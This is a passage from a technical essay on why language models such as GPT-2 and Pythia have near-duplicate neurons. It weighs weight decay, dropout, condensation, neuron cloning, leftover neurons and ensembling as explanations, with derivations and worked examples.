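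The third finding is that GPT-2 small has more redundancy in its weights than the other two models, as well as more universal neurons. The chance level is the same for GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, and it differs far too little between GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium to explain a substantial gap. Dropout can't be the only cause. GPT-2 small had it and Pythia-160M did not, but GPT-2 medium had the same dropout as GPT-2 small and still showed less redundancy. Size can't be the only cause either, as with the share of universal neurons. Because the comparison includes only one model of each kind, the cause can't be narrowed down further than some combination of size, data and training.

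### A newer measurement between layers

The closest newer measurement of weight similarity within a model seems to be in *DOCS*, by Min and Wang (2025). They compared pairs of layers in Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and other large models. For each neuron in one layer, they found the highest absolute cosine with any neuron in the other. They fitted a Gumbel distribution, a standard curve for the largest of many random values, to these values. Its location parameter, which is roughly the most common value of the best match, served as their index of how similar the two layers are.

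Neighbouring layers were more similar than distant ones, and some models had clusters of similar layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, layers 7 to 12 had an index about twice as high as other layers for one of the matrices of input weights. The neurons in these layers may still not be much alike. With 4,096 dimensions and 14,336 neurons per layer, the chance level of the index is about 0.07. If the other layers are close to that, an index twice as high still means that most neurons are nearly perpendicular to their best match. In Gemma-2-27B, the first and last layers were also unexpectedly similar, which Min and Wang attribute to their close connection to the token embeddings.

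The index would probably miss duplicates, which it was not designed to find. If 1% of neurons had exact copies and the best match for the other 99% were 0.15, the most common value would still be about 0.15, and the average would be only slightly higher, at 0.16. The redundancy score in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* is such an average, although it compares vectors that represent what neurons respond to, not the neurons' weights. Duplicates are easiest to see in the upper tail of the full distribution, so the histograms for GPT-2 are useful.

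Min and Wang compared different layers, but neurons can be merged exactly only within one layer. Their procedure wouldn't work unchanged on a single layer, because each neuron's best match would be itself and the index would be 1. They also left out the gate vectors for the Llama models. There appears to be no published count of near-identical neurons within the layers of a large gated model.

### Why activations can agree when weights do not

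The scarcity of exact copies would be puzzling if similar activations required similar weights. They do not, and the reason is visible in the formula for the correlation. Before the nonlinearity, the values of two neurons are $z_1 = w_1\cdot\hat{x} + b_1$ and $z_2 = w_2\cdot\hat{x} + b_2$. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of $\hat{x}$ over a body of text, the covariance of the two values is $w_1^\top \Sigma w_2$, and their correlation is

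$$\rho = \frac{w_1^\top \Sigma\, w_2}{\sqrt{(w_1^\top \Sigma\, w_1)(w_2^\top \Sigma\, w_2)}} .$$

If the input varied equally in all directions, $\Sigma$ would be a multiple of the identity matrix and the correlation would equal the cosine. Otherwise, each direction counts in proportion to its variance, so a small shared component in a high-variance direction can outweigh all the other components.

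For example, let $c$ be a direction in which the residual stream has 100 times the variance that it has in any other. Two neurons have weight vectors of length 1. Each has a component of 0.3 along $c$, and the remainders, of length 0.954, are perpendicular to each other. Their cosine is $0.3^2 = 0.09$, which is lower than the best match that a random neuron would have in GPT-2. Their correlation is

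$$\rho = \frac{100 \times 0.09}{100 \times 0.09 + 0.91} \approx 0.91 .$$

Two neurons can also look like near-copies by their weights even though, on most text, one rises when the other falls. If the two neurons instead have the same remainder but components of 0.3 and −0.3 along $c$, the cosine is $0.91 - 0.09 = 0.82$, while the correlation is about −0.82.

Multiplying both weight vectors by the matrix square root of $\Sigma$ would make their cosine equal to the correlation. Folding in $\gamma$ does part of this by rescaling the input weights by numbers that the model itself applies. The covariance supplies the rest of the scale, but it is computed from a particular body of text, so a cosine that includes it depends on that text as well as on the weights.

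Neurons in different layers can also have correlated values because the residual stream brings much of the same information to each of them. Min and Wang give this as a reason why layers with dissimilar weights can have similar activations. In the formula, the covariance between the two layers' inputs replaces $\Sigma$ in the numerator.

The nonlinearity complicates the measurement because it flattens the values on which neurons are inactive. If two neurons' values follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.9, only a little more than half of the top 1% of tokens for one are also in the top 1% for the other. Such neurons are active together much less often than their overall correlation suggests. Gurnee and colleagues found that most neurons have roughly normal values before the nonlinearity. Universal neurons, which are strongly active on only a few tokens, are the exception.

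Two neurons can both respond strongly to the beginning-of-sequence token even if their weights have little in common. In GPT-2 medium, the normalised vector at that token has length 32, so a neuron with input weights of length 1 and a component of only 0.2 along that vector receives an input of 6.4 before the bias. Two such neurons can have a cosine of just 0.04 between their weights. The 105 neurons that respond to this token could therefore be duplicates with respect to it and have almost unrelated weights otherwise.

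### What the scarcity of copies implies

Gurnee and colleagues took the lack of literal duplicates as evidence for ensembling and for the rare-feature explanation. It does count against any explanation in which the extra neurons are exact copies. If training had split one neuron into several with the same input weights, many cosines would be near 1.

However, "very few" depends on how many neurons are compared. If all 105 beginning-of-sequence neurons in GPT-2 medium were exact copies of one another, they would still make up only about 0.1% of its neurons and would hardly show in a histogram of the whole model. They would be easier to see among the 1,253 universal neurons, which is why the colouring matters. A more direct test would start from pairs of neurons with nearly the same activations and then compare their weights. This would show what share of the apparent duplicates are copies,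 whereas the nearest-neighbour search mixes them with tens of thousands of other neurons.

Even a perfect count of exact copies could not distinguish ensembling from rare features. Suppose that the neurons in a group have input weights

$$w_i = s + r_i ,$$

where $s$ is the part they share and the remainders $r_i$ are perpendicular to $s$ and to one another. If all the remainders have the same length, the cosine between any two neurons is

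$$\cos(w_i, w_j) = \frac{\|s\|^2}{\|s\|^2 + \|r\|^2} .$$

Under the rare-feature explanation, each remainder $r_i$ points towards the rare features that neuron $i$ also represents. Under ensembling, the remainders expose the neurons to different sources of error. If the shared and unshared parts are equally long, the cosine is 0.5 in both cases. Observing 0.5 instead of 1 therefore supports both explanations equally.

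Comparing the output weights of the same pairs might help more. Members of an ensemble should add similar vectors to the residual stream. Neurons that serve different rare features would need at least partly different output weights for later layers to benefit from the difference. Groups with fairly similar input weights and nearly identical output weights would therefore be evidence for ensembling. Two separate histograms can't reveal such groups. The test would still not be conclusive, since parts of the ensemble members' output weights could serve other purposes or none.

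The lack of copies doesn't rule out neurons left over from training. A neuron that was useful early on may have had different weights from its apparent duplicate all along. Weight decay would not bring the directions of their weight vectors closer together, because it shrinks every entry of a vector by the same factor. A leftover neuron might have unusually short weight vectors, but cosine similarity does not measure length. The explanations based on weight decay and dropout also remain possible in a weaker form, in which training favors spreading a computation over neurons that are similar but not identical.

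Gurnee and colleagues suggested that duplication may be a relatively small effect in general, because universal neurons are so much more similar to their closest matches than other neurons are. If duplication is largely confined to the few per cent of neurons that are universal, the model as a whole wastes little capacity, even if several of the five explanations are correct for those neurons.

### Large weights that do nothing useful

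One way to tell rare features from noise is to look at the part of the weights that two similar neurons do not share. If the remainder for one neuron points towards the embedding of a rare word, that word might be one of its rare features, but a study of a very small model gives reason to be careful with this inference. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2026), Turner, Wu and Batson of Anthropic trained a one-layer transformer with a 256-dimensional residual stream. They calculated how strongly each component affects every other through that stream, for instance how much the current token directly raises the score of each possible next token. These connections are called virtual weights because the model does not store them separately, and they are calculated by multiplying its stored matrices.

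The model has about 2.9 million parameters but roughly 331 million virtual weights. With so many connections passing through 256 dimensions, training can't set each one independently. Creating a useful virtual weight also creates others, because their directions overlap. Turner, Wu and Batson call a virtual weight "interference" if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

They measured two properties to find such weights. A weight's effectiveness is an estimate of how much the model's predictions would change without it, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. Its helpfulness is the average increase in the model's loss from removing it, so a weight with negative helpfulness is harmful. For example, the strongest direct connection from the token "IN" is to the token "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This connection is harmful whenever it has any effect,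 but other parts of the model usually outweigh it, and its effectiveness is about a thousandth that of the most effective connections from "IN".

The size of a virtual weight was a poor guide to how useful it was. A feature for Chinese text had its largest weights on pieces of Chinese characters and punctuation, and these were helpful. But a feature for the ends of words in French and other European languages had its largest weights on Arabic-script tokens, where they were ineffective or harmful. Removing the 70% of virtual weights with the lowest effectiveness raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms). Removing the smallest 70% instead did much more damage.

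The overlap between a neuron's input weights and a token's embedding in GPT-2 is a connection of the same kind. GPT-2 small fits embeddings for 50,257 tokens into 768 dimensions, so even a neuron with random weights would have a cosine of roughly 0.17 with the closest embedding. Such an overlap might be a rare feature, or it might be interference that almost never affects a prediction. Similarly, if two neurons have similar activations and a cosine of 0.5, the parts of their weights that differ may have little function, in which case the neurons would be closer to real duplicates than they appear from their weights.

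No one knows how often this happens in GPT-2. The small model had no normalisation, biases or weight decay, and its loss was still falling when training stopped. Turner, Wu and Batson studied connections between tokens, positions and features, and did not compare neurons with one another. Their measure of helpfulness would still suit the question well, because one could remove only the part of a neuron's input weights that its apparent duplicate does not share and see whether the loss rises, and on which tokens.

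## Exact copies: weight decay, dropout and the course of training

GPT-2 has few near-identical weight vectors. This is evidence against a proposed cause of duplication only if that cause would produce exact copies. Weight decay, dropout and the early stages of training can each produce exact copies under some conditions. Whether GPT-2 met those conditions depends on its nonlinearity, where dropout is applied and how the optimiser updates the weights.

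### Weight decay

In its textbook form, weight decay adds a penalty to the loss that is proportional to the sum of all squared weights. Leaving the bias aside, a neuron's share of that sum is

$$\|w_{\text{in}}\|^2 + \|w_{\text{out}}\|^2 .$$

Weight decay penalizes the square of each weight, so one large weight adds more to the penalty than two weights of half the size. This appears to be the incentive Gurnee and colleagues suggested for spreading out a computation.

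Suppose two identical neurons each have input and output weight vectors of length 1. Their total weight decay penalty, the sum of the squared lengths, is 4. One neuron with the same input weights and an output vector of length 2 produces the same output with a penalty of 1 + 4 = 5, so the two copies appear to have the lower penalty.

However, the merged neuron doesn't have to keep its input weights. ReLU satisfies $\mathrm{ReLU}(az) = a\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ for any positive $a$, so we can multiply the input weights and bias by $\sqrt2$ and divide the output weights by $\sqrt2$ without changing what the neuron does. Both weight vectors then have length $\sqrt2$ and the penalty is 2 + 2 = 4, so weight decay no longer favors copying.

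The same holds for other lengths. If a neuron has input weights of length $r$ and output weights of length $c$, splitting it into $k$ equal copies gives a penalty of $kr^2 + c^2/k$, which is at least $2rc$. A single ReLU neuron can also reach $2rc$ by rescaling. The penalty is therefore the same for one neuron, two or ten, provided that each has input and output vectors of equal length.

The tie also requires the copies to have parallel output vectors. If their output vectors $v_1$ and $v_2$ point in different directions, and the input vectors have length 1 before rescaling, the cheapest versions of the two arrangements cost

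$$2\|v_1\| + 2\|v_2\| \;\ge\; 2\|v_1 + v_2\| ,$$

with the two copies on the left and the merged neuron on the right. For perpendicular output vectors of length 1, the copies cost 4 and the merged neuron about 2.83. The copies waste weight on components that the sum doesn't need. Two neurons with the same input weights also receive the same gradient for their output weights, because they have the same activation, so the penalty gradually removes any difference between their output vectors. Weight decay thus tends to make such neurons more alike, but it doesn't reward having two of them.

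The argument is not exact for GELU, which doesn't scale the way ReLU does. According to *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks* (2026), the only ways to enlarge a layer that preserve its function for any nonlinearity are splitting neurons and adding neurons whose contributions cancel. Rescaling is not one of them, so a GELU neuron with larger input weights and smaller output weights only approximates the original.

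The approximation is good, though. The curves $\mathrm{GELU}(z)$ and $\mathrm{GELU}(\sqrt2 z)/\sqrt2$ differ by at most about 0.08, near $z = \pm1.2$. Neuron A from the earlier example receives an input of 2 on years and −2 on other tokens. Rescaling changes its activations, measured in the original units, from 1.95 and −0.05 to about 2.00 and 0.00. Both rise by the same 0.04, so the difference between them remains exactly 2, and the layer's output bias can cancel the shift.

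Weight decay can still favor copying neurons that depend on the curved part of GELU near zero and so can't rescale freely. Splitting such a neuron in two lowers the penalty if its output vector is more than $\sqrt2$ times as long as its input vector. Universal neurons are poor candidates for splitting because they mostly use the nearly straight parts of the curve.

Rescaling would be irrelevant if training never found the cheaper version. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation*, derived how it does so in a network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, one input and one output. Let $a$ be a neuron's output weight, $r$ the length of its input weight vector with the bias included, $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty, and $q$ the correlation between the network's current errors and the activation that a neuron with this direction and unit length would have.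 Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps,

$$\frac{da}{dt} = -2rq - \lambda a, \qquad \frac{dr}{dt} = -2aq - \lambda r .$$

When one computes the change in $a^2 - r^2$, the terms with $q$ cancel and leave

$$a^2 - r^2 = e^{-2\lambda t}\,(a_0^2 - r_0^2),$$

where $a_0$ and $r_0$ are the starting values. A neuron that starts with an output weight of 2 and an input length of 1 has an imbalance of 3, which falls to 0.4 by the time $t = 1/\lambda$. Training with this penalty therefore balances the neuron without splitting it.

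This derivation fails for AdamW, the optimiser developers usually use to train language models. AdamW divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its typical size, so the terms with $q$ no longer cancel. It also applies the decay as a separate step, so training does not minimise the loss plus a sum of squares, and comparing penalties of 4 and 5 is only a rough guide. AdamW might favour copies for another reason. Its step size depends little on the size of the gradient, so two copies can change the layer's output about twice as fast as one neuron can. This would be an advantage only during training, and apparently no one has tested whether it matters.

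If weight decay had spread one balanced neuron over $k$ copies, each copy would have only $1/k$ of the original's squared norm. But Gurnee and colleagues noticed the duplicates among universal neurons, which they found typically have larger norms than other neurons in the same layer. This is only mild evidence against the weight decay explanation, because copies of a neuron with a very large norm could still have large norms themselves.

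### Dropout on neurons and dropout on the layer's output

When dropout zeroes values at random with probability $p$, it divides the remaining ones by $1-p$ so that the average stays the same. A value $c$ then has a variance of

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,c^2 .$$

At $p = 0.1$, the standard deviation is a third of the value itself.

If dropout acts on neuron activations, copies reduce this noise. Suppose a layer has to add a total of $C$ in some direction, and $k$ neurons contribute $C/k$ each. The model drops each neuron independently, so the variances add up:

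$$k \cdot \frac{p}{1-p}\left(\frac{C}{k}\right)^2 = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{C^2}{k} .$$

With one neuron and $p = 0.1$, the standard deviation is 33% of $C$. With four neurons it is 17%, and with sixteen 8%. For a squared-error loss, the expected loss rises by exactly the variance, so spreading the feature over more neurons directly lowers it. Rescaling removed the corresponding advantage under weight decay, but it can't remove this one, because it leaves each neuron's contribution unchanged.

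This form of dropout favours exact copies over neurons that are only similar. If the contributions $c_1, \dots, c_k$ on some input add up to $C$, the sum of their squares is lowest when they are all equal. The noise is therefore lowest on every input only if the $k$ neurons always contribute equally, as exact copies do. A real layer has to compute many features, so it can't use all of its neurons to copy one of them, but dropout would still favour copying to some extent.

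In these GPT-2 models, dropout has a rate of 0.1 but acts on the coordinates of the layer's output vector, after the layer has summed its neurons. Writing $y$ for that vector, the noise in coordinate $j$ has variance

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,y_j^2 .$$

The formula doesn't include the number of neurons, so one neuron and ten copies that produce the same $y$ have the same noise. This form of dropout therefore gives no advantage to copies within a layer.

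Dropout does favor spreading the output over many coordinates. Suppose a later layer reads $y$ along $y$'s own direction. If $y$ lies on a single coordinate, the noise is again 33% of the signal. If $y$ is spread evenly over all 768 coordinates of GPT-2 small, the noise is only about 1.2%. A single neuron can spread its output this way because its output weight vector can have non-zero entries in all 768 coordinates.

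Spreading a feature over layers would reduce the noise further, because dropout makes a new random choice of which values to zero in each layer. Two neurons in different layers that each add half the vector would halve the variance, reducing the noise from 1.2% to 0.85%. GPT-2's dropout could therefore give a slight advantage to duplicates in different layers.

The noise also reaches the neurons of later layers through the residual stream. Exact copies within a layer would not help there either, because they receive the same noisy vector. Averaging over neurons with different input weights might help, which would be a form of ensembling.

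Neither these calculations nor the earlier comparison of the three models' weights makes dropout a likely source of exact copies in GPT-2.

### Condensation: neurons that turn towards the same direction

Training starts from random weights, so no two neurons are copies at first. They can become copies only if their input weight vectors, with biases included, turn towards a common direction. Researchers call it condensation when the vectors of many neurons gather around a few directions. ReLU neurons with the same direction have proportional activations, so a much narrower network could compute the same function as a wide network that has condensed completely.

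Condensation can happen very early in training if the initial weights are small enough. While all the weights are tiny, the network's output is close to zero, so its errors are roughly the targets themselves and do not depend on what the individual neurons do. In the network of Xu and colleagues, a neuron's direction is an angle $\theta$, which changes as

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -2\,\frac{a}{r}\,\frac{dq}{d\theta} .$$

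A neuron's rate of turning depends on the ratio of its output to input weights and not on their overall size, so a tiny neuron turns as fast as a large one. But the tiny neuron's length grows roughly exponentially from almost nothing. Growing from 0.001 to 1 takes three times as long as growing from 0.1 to 1, and the neuron can turn further in that time. *Early Neuron Alignment in Two-layer ReLU Networks with Small Initialization* (2023) summarises the process as "align then fit", in which the neurons change direction while small, and some or all of them then grow to fit the data.

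Different neurons end up with weights in the same direction because they all follow the same equation during training. *An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning* (2025) notes that if this equation has fewer stable directions than the layer has neurons, many neurons must approach the same ones. *Early alignment in two-layer networks training is a two-edged sword* (2024) proves that when the initial weights are small, nearly all neurons either align with one of a few directions or stop moving and have no effect on the network's output.

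With large initial weights, a sufficiently wide network can fit the data while its neurons' weight vectors barely change direction, so condensation need not occur. According to work that Xu and colleagues cite, dropout can still cause condensation, which is consistent with the calculation for dropout on neurons. Xu and colleagues studied whether weight decay can also cause it.

Weight decay can turn a neuron only indirectly, through the errors it prevents the network from removing. In the analysis by Xu and colleagues, the network first fits the data quickly. Weight decay keeps shrinking the weights, so the network's outputs remain slightly wrong. The remaining errors correlate more with some directions than others, and they slowly turn the neurons towards those directions. As the weights shrink, the errors grow and this effect becomes stronger. Once the sizes of the neurons have settled,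 the angles between neurons in each group shrink exponentially.

The process was slow in their main experiment, in which 200 neurons fit only four data points. The loss reached its minimum at epoch 447 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). The neurons still pointed in scattered directions at epoch 16,000, but by epoch 80,000 they had formed tight groups. Xu and colleagues also trained a small transformer on an artificial task. The rows of two attention matrices in its first layer became aligned when weight decay was 0.8, but not without weight decay. Xu and colleagues did not report on the transformer's MLP neurons, and they describe a theory of these dynamics for transformers as an open problem.

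Language-model training is very different from these settings. With a four-point data set, only a few directions are available to the neurons. In the one-dimensional network, the number of possible directions is at most four times the number of data points, but this limit is too loose to be useful for a large body of text. Text also contains far more features than a layer has neurons, which should make it inefficient for many neurons to share one direction.

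GPT-2's weights rule out complete condensation, but not partial condensation. Neurons' weights might align with the same common word early in training, then diverge in other respects as the model learns rarer distinctions. This would produce functional duplicates without exact copies, and comparing early checkpoints could show whether it happened.

### Copies made on purpose

Creating exact copies is a more direct way to find out what training does to them. Developers commonly do this in model growth, where they enlarge a trained network and continue training it instead of starting again from random weights. *Net2Net* (Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens, 2015) introduced the basic method for widening a layer. It copies randomly chosen neurons and divides each one's output weights equally among its copies, so the wider network initially computes the same function as the narrower one.

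Nothing in ordinary training then separates the copies. Write $g$ for the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output on one token, $x$ for the layer's input, and $z$ for the neuron's value before the nonlinearity. The gradients for the neuron's weights are

$$\nabla_{w_{\text{out}}} = \sigma(z)\,g, \qquad \nabla_{w_{\text{in}}} = (g\cdot w_{\text{out}})\,\sigma'(z)\,x .$$

Two neurons with identical weights have the same gradients on every token, so each update changes them by the same amount. AdamW doesn't alter this if its running averages for the two neurons also start equal. Dropout on the layer's output doesn't alter it either, because it changes $g$ for both neurons in the same way.

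Dropout on the neurons themselves does separate copies, since it often drops one while the other remains active. Chen and colleagues therefore considered exact copies acceptable when the widened layer has randomness of this kind, and otherwise recommended adding a little noise to the copied weights. *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* (2026) follows the same practice and optionally adds small Gaussian noise. But dropout on neurons also favors equal contributions from the copies, so how far they diverge depends on how much the network would gain if they did different things.

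The experiments in *Net2Net* suggest that the copies can become useful. Chen and colleagues started from an image classifier with about 30% of the usual parameters in most layers and widened it to the standard size. After further training, it was as accurate as a standard network trained from random weights, and it reached that accuracy sooner. If all the copies had stayed identical, the widened network would have had no more capacity than the small one, so many copies had probably diverged, but Chen and colleagues did not measure how similar they were.

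Samragh, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Smart*, tracked the similarity of copied weights in language models. Their method, HyperCloning, copies weights and doubles the width of the residual stream. They used it to enlarge models from the OPT, Pythia and OLMo families, for instance from 350 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and then trained the larger models without added noise. The cosine similarity between copied blocks of weights started at 1 and fell during training in most layers. They suggest dropout as the likely cause. Adding noise to break the symmetry between the copies made little difference to accuracy.

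The measurement compares the two halves of each row of the input weight matrix, where each row contains one neuron's input weights. It therefore shows that each neuron began to weight the two halves of the doubled residual stream differently. A neuron and its clone could both change in this way and still be identical to each other, so these results don't show that cloned neurons diverged.

The other evidence from Samragh and colleagues has a similar limitation. At first, half of the singular values of the cloned matrices in their OLMo model were zero, so the matrices used only half of their possible dimensions. After training, the singular values resembled those of a model trained from random weights. But each MLP layer in this model has 16,384 neurons, while the residual stream has only 4,096 dimensions. A matrix of input weights can use all 4,096 dimensions with only 4,096 distinct neurons,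 a quarter of the total, so it could do so even if every neuron belonged to an identical pair.

Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence on cloned neurons in *SPARKLING*. They trained a language model whose MLP layers are made up of many small MLPs, called experts, only some of which are active on each token. Halfway through a run of 200 billion tokens, they doubled each expert from 512 to 1,024 neurons. They compared several ways of setting the new weights, always scaling the weights so that the activations kept their typical size. Copying both the input and output weights gave clearly worse results at the end of training than using random weights or zeros for at least one of the two.

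Yu and colleagues attribute this to the identical gradients, which leave the new neurons redundant, and they argue that the problem occurs with both AdamW and Muon, a newer optimiser. They fix it by resetting the optimiser's running averages for the new weights only and giving those weights a different learning-rate schedule. With this change, the widened models outperformed models trained at full width from the start, while using up to 35% less training compute.

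Exact copies can therefore survive long training, even when the model would benefit from using the neurons differently. This strengthens the inference from GPT-2's weights, because if its training had produced many exact copies at some point, there is no obvious reason they would have separated. The result does not extend to neurons that were only similar. Their gradients differ slightly from the start, and the difference can grow if having the neurons do different things lowers the loss.

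### Neurons left over from earlier training

Gurnee and colleagues cite *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* (Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues, 2023) for the possibility that some duplicates are leftovers with no remaining use. Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues followed the neurons of Pythia-70M through its saved checkpoints.

Quirke and colleagues looked for neurons that distinguish German text from English. For each neuron, they fitted a threshold on its activation using 16,000 examples and calculated its F1 score on another 4,000. F1 is a measure of accuracy that equals 1 when every example is classified correctly. At some point in training, 229 neurons scored at least 0.85. Most of them developed this ability around checkpoint 10, when the model was also learning to predict both languages, and lost it by about checkpoint 15.

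One neuron in layer 3 developed differently. Its score continued to improve until checkpoint 30, when it reached 0.97. The model also gradually came to depend on this neuron. To measure this, Quirke and colleagues fixed the neuron's activation at its average on English text. At checkpoint 20, this raised the loss on German text by 0.4%, and at checkpoint 100 by more than 10%. Neurons in later layers had begun to use its signal to recognise word fragments that are common in German.

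These findings show that a model can have many neurons for one feature early in training. They support the leftover explanation less than they first appear to, because a leftover duplicate would have to keep responding to the feature. Most of the 229 apparent duplicates stopped detecting German as training continued, and Quirke and colleagues describe them as quickly repurposed.

It is also unclear whether the neurons were ever useful. When Quirke and colleagues disabled them one at a time at various checkpoints, most had no noticeable effect on the loss in either language. If several neurons carried the same information, the others might have compensated for the disabled one. But the neurons may also have separated the two languages only because many directions in the residual stream did so at that stage. Quirke and colleagues leave open why so many formed. They compare them to class-selective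 neurons in image classifiers, which also appear early and then disappear. In the image classifiers, however, removing single neurons had an effect that grew and later declined, so those neurons seem to have been useful for a time.

The GPT-2 checkpoints cover a much later period, between 100,000 and 300,000 training steps. Nandan and colleagues found that more than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at a later one. This share was above 90% in the last two layers and lowest between about the second and fifth layers. It was slightly lower over the whole period than between neighbouring checkpoints, which indicates that the set of universal neurons changed gradually.

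Other neurons must have become universal during this period, since the total share rose. If 80% of the neurons that were universal at step 100,000 remained so, about a third of the final group became universal after that step. The persistent neurons could include leftovers from the first quarter of training, but the newer ones could not, unless they had returned to an earlier function.

We cannot tell from a neuron's persistence whether it is a leftover, because a leftover could have the same activations as a useful neuron at every checkpoint. Nandan and colleagues found that removing all the universal neurons together damages the model's predictions, but some of those neurons could still be leftovers.

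Weight decay makes long-lived leftovers less plausible. A neuron with no effect on the loss receives no gradient to counteract the decay, so its weights shrink at every step. Samragh and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.05 and a maximum learning rate of 0.00015 for two of their models. If the learning rate stayed there, an idle neuron's weight vectors would shrink to 47% of their length in 100,000 steps and to about 11% in 300,000. The large norms of universal neurons therefore suggest that most of them still affect the loss.

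AdamW can prevent a nearly idle neuron from shrinking to zero, because it turns even tiny gradients into steps of ordinary size. If those gradients are mostly random, the steps would also change the direction of the neuron's weight vector, and the neuron would gradually stop resembling its duplicate. A neuron that remains a recognisable duplicate for a long time therefore probably still benefits the model, though perhaps only very slightly.

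Evidence that a duplicate neuron is a leftover would have to come from its training history. If it is a leftover, removing it should raise the loss at an early checkpoint but not at the end of training, even on the rare tokens that activate it but not its partner. Between those checkpoints, its weight vectors should shrink in length while its activations continue to match its partner's.

Researchers would also have to remove the partner, alone and then together with the neuron. Removing both should do considerably more damage than removing the partner alone if the two share the work, but no more if the neuron is a leftover. Checkpoints of the GPT-2 and Pythia models are available, so researchers could run these tests on the unigram duplicates without training a new model.

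## Ensembling: several noisy estimates of one feature

Neurons that respond to the same feature but make different errors can be more accurate together than any of them is alone. This ensembling explanation is consistent with GPT-2 having few neurons with near-identical weights.

### How much averaging helps

Suppose $k$ neurons each estimate the value $f$ of a feature, and neuron $i$ gives $f + e_i$. The errors $e_i$ have mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, and any two of them have correlation $\rho$. If each neuron contributes $1/k$ of the total output, the residual stream receives the average of the estimates. The variance of its error is

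$$\frac{1}{k^2}\Big[k\sigma^2 + k(k-1)\rho\sigma^2\Big] = \sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right).$$

Four neurons with independent errors ($\rho = 0$) reduce the variance to $0.25\sigma^2$. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, four neurons reduce it only to $0.625\sigma^2$, and adding more neurons cannot bring it below $0.5\sigma^2$. With a correlation of 1, as for exact copies, the variance stays at $\sigma^2$.

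Ensembling helps a language model because noise in its scores raises its loss. If the model gives an event the probability $p$, and small noise of variance $v$ enters the log-odds, the expected loss rises by about $\tfrac12 p(1-p)v$. At $p = 0.5$ and $v = 0.4$, the increase is 0.05 nats. Adding a second neuron with independent errors halves this increase, but adding a fifth lowers the loss by only another 0.0025 nats. Ensembling therefore predicts small groups of similar neurons, since beyond some size the model would gain more by using the next neuron for a different feature.

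### Where independent errors could come from

Dropout is off when a trained network is in use, so the same text always produces the same activations. "Error" here means the gap between a neuron's activation and the feature's true value. Two neurons have independent errors if these gaps are unrelated across many inputs.

Interference could produce such gaps. If two neurons' input weights overlap with different unrelated features, those features disturb the neurons on different tokens. Interference can also disturb all the neurons in a group at once, which would raise $\rho$. Imperfect detection could also produce gaps. For instance, the model can only infer from clues whether the next token will be a year. One neuron might respond to the phrase "born in" and another to a preceding month, and each would miss some of the cases that the other catches.

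There is a difficulty with ensembles inside a single layer. Before the nonlinearity, each neuron computes a dot product, and an average of dot products is itself a dot product:

$$\frac1k\sum_i w_i \cdot x = \Big(\frac1k\sum_i w_i\Big)\cdot x .$$

A single neuron with the average of the input weights could therefore do the averaging by itself, often better. Suppose four GELU neurons each receive an input of −2 when their feature is absent, and an unrelated feature raises one neuron's input to 2. The four activations then average 0.45, a partial false alarm. The single neuron receives −1, so its activation is −0.16, close to the −0.05 it would have without the unrelated feature.

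Separate neurons do better when interference is large and negative. Suppose the feature is present and gives all four neurons an input of 2, but an unrelated feature lowers one neuron's input by 20. The other three remain active, and the average output is 1.47. The single neuron receives $2 - 5 = -3$ and is inactive. So an ensemble within one layer outperforms one well-chosen neuron only if the nonlinearity limits the damage from some errors, and nobody seems to have checked how often this happens in GPT-2.

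The difficulty doesn't arise for neurons in different layers, because a later neuron can use evidence that was not available earlier.

### Neurons that promote or suppress the same tokens

The main evidence for ensembling in GPT-2 comes from the output weights of late-layer neurons rather than their activations. The model multiplies the final residual stream vector by the unembedding matrix $W_U$ to get a score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. For a neuron with output weights $w_{\text{out}}$, the product $W_U w_{\text{out}}$ therefore approximates how much the neuron raises or lowers each token's logit.

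Gurnee and colleagues found three common patterns in these products. Prediction neurons raise the logits of a coherent set of tokens, such as the years from 1700 to 2050, and leave most others nearly unchanged. Suppression neurons lower the logits of a similar set, such as tokens that contain an opening parenthesis. Partition neurons split the whole vocabulary, for instance by raising tokens that begin with a space and lowering the rest. Almost all the universal neurons in the later layers of GPT-2 medium belonged to one of these types.

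The kurtosis and skew of a neuron's logit effects can pick out prediction and suppression neurons automatically. Kurtosis is high when a few values lie far from the rest, and the sign of the skew shows which side they are on. A neuron that raised the logits of 350 of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens by the same amount and left the others alone would have a kurtosis of about 142, compared with 3 for a normal distribution, and a skew of about 12. If it lowered those logits instead, the kurtosis would be the same and the skew would be about −12.

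In all five GPT-2 medium models, prediction neurons became more common from about the middle layer onwards, and suppression neurons became much more common at the very end. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, which might have produced this pattern. Gurnee and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters and found largely the same results.

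Two further observations led them to the idea of an ensemble. Many prediction and suppression neurons affect the same class of tokens, and the suppression neurons are active far more often when the next token belongs to the class they suppress. For example, a neuron that lowers the logits of years is most active just before a year.

This can make the model's probabilities more accurate. Suppose years make up 1% of tokens, and a suppression neuron is active at 2% of positions, 30% of which come before a year. The neuron is then active before 60% of years and only 1.4% of other tokens. Yet at the positions where it is active, the next token is usually not a year. If earlier layers had given years a probability of 50% at those positions, lowering it to 30% would reduce the expected loss for predicting whether the next token is a year from 0.69 to 0.61 nats.

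Gurnee and colleagues suppose that suppression neurons are active when a year is plausible but not certain, and that several neurons with partly independent errors combine into a more robust and better calibrated estimate of whether a year comes next. They did not measure whether the errors are independent. The correlation between two neurons' activations isn't enough to calculate the correlation between their errors, $\rho$, without knowing how much of each neuron's variance is error. For example, if the feature's variance is nine times that of each neuron's error, the activations have a correlation of 0.9 when the errors are independent and 0.95 when $\rho = 0.5$.

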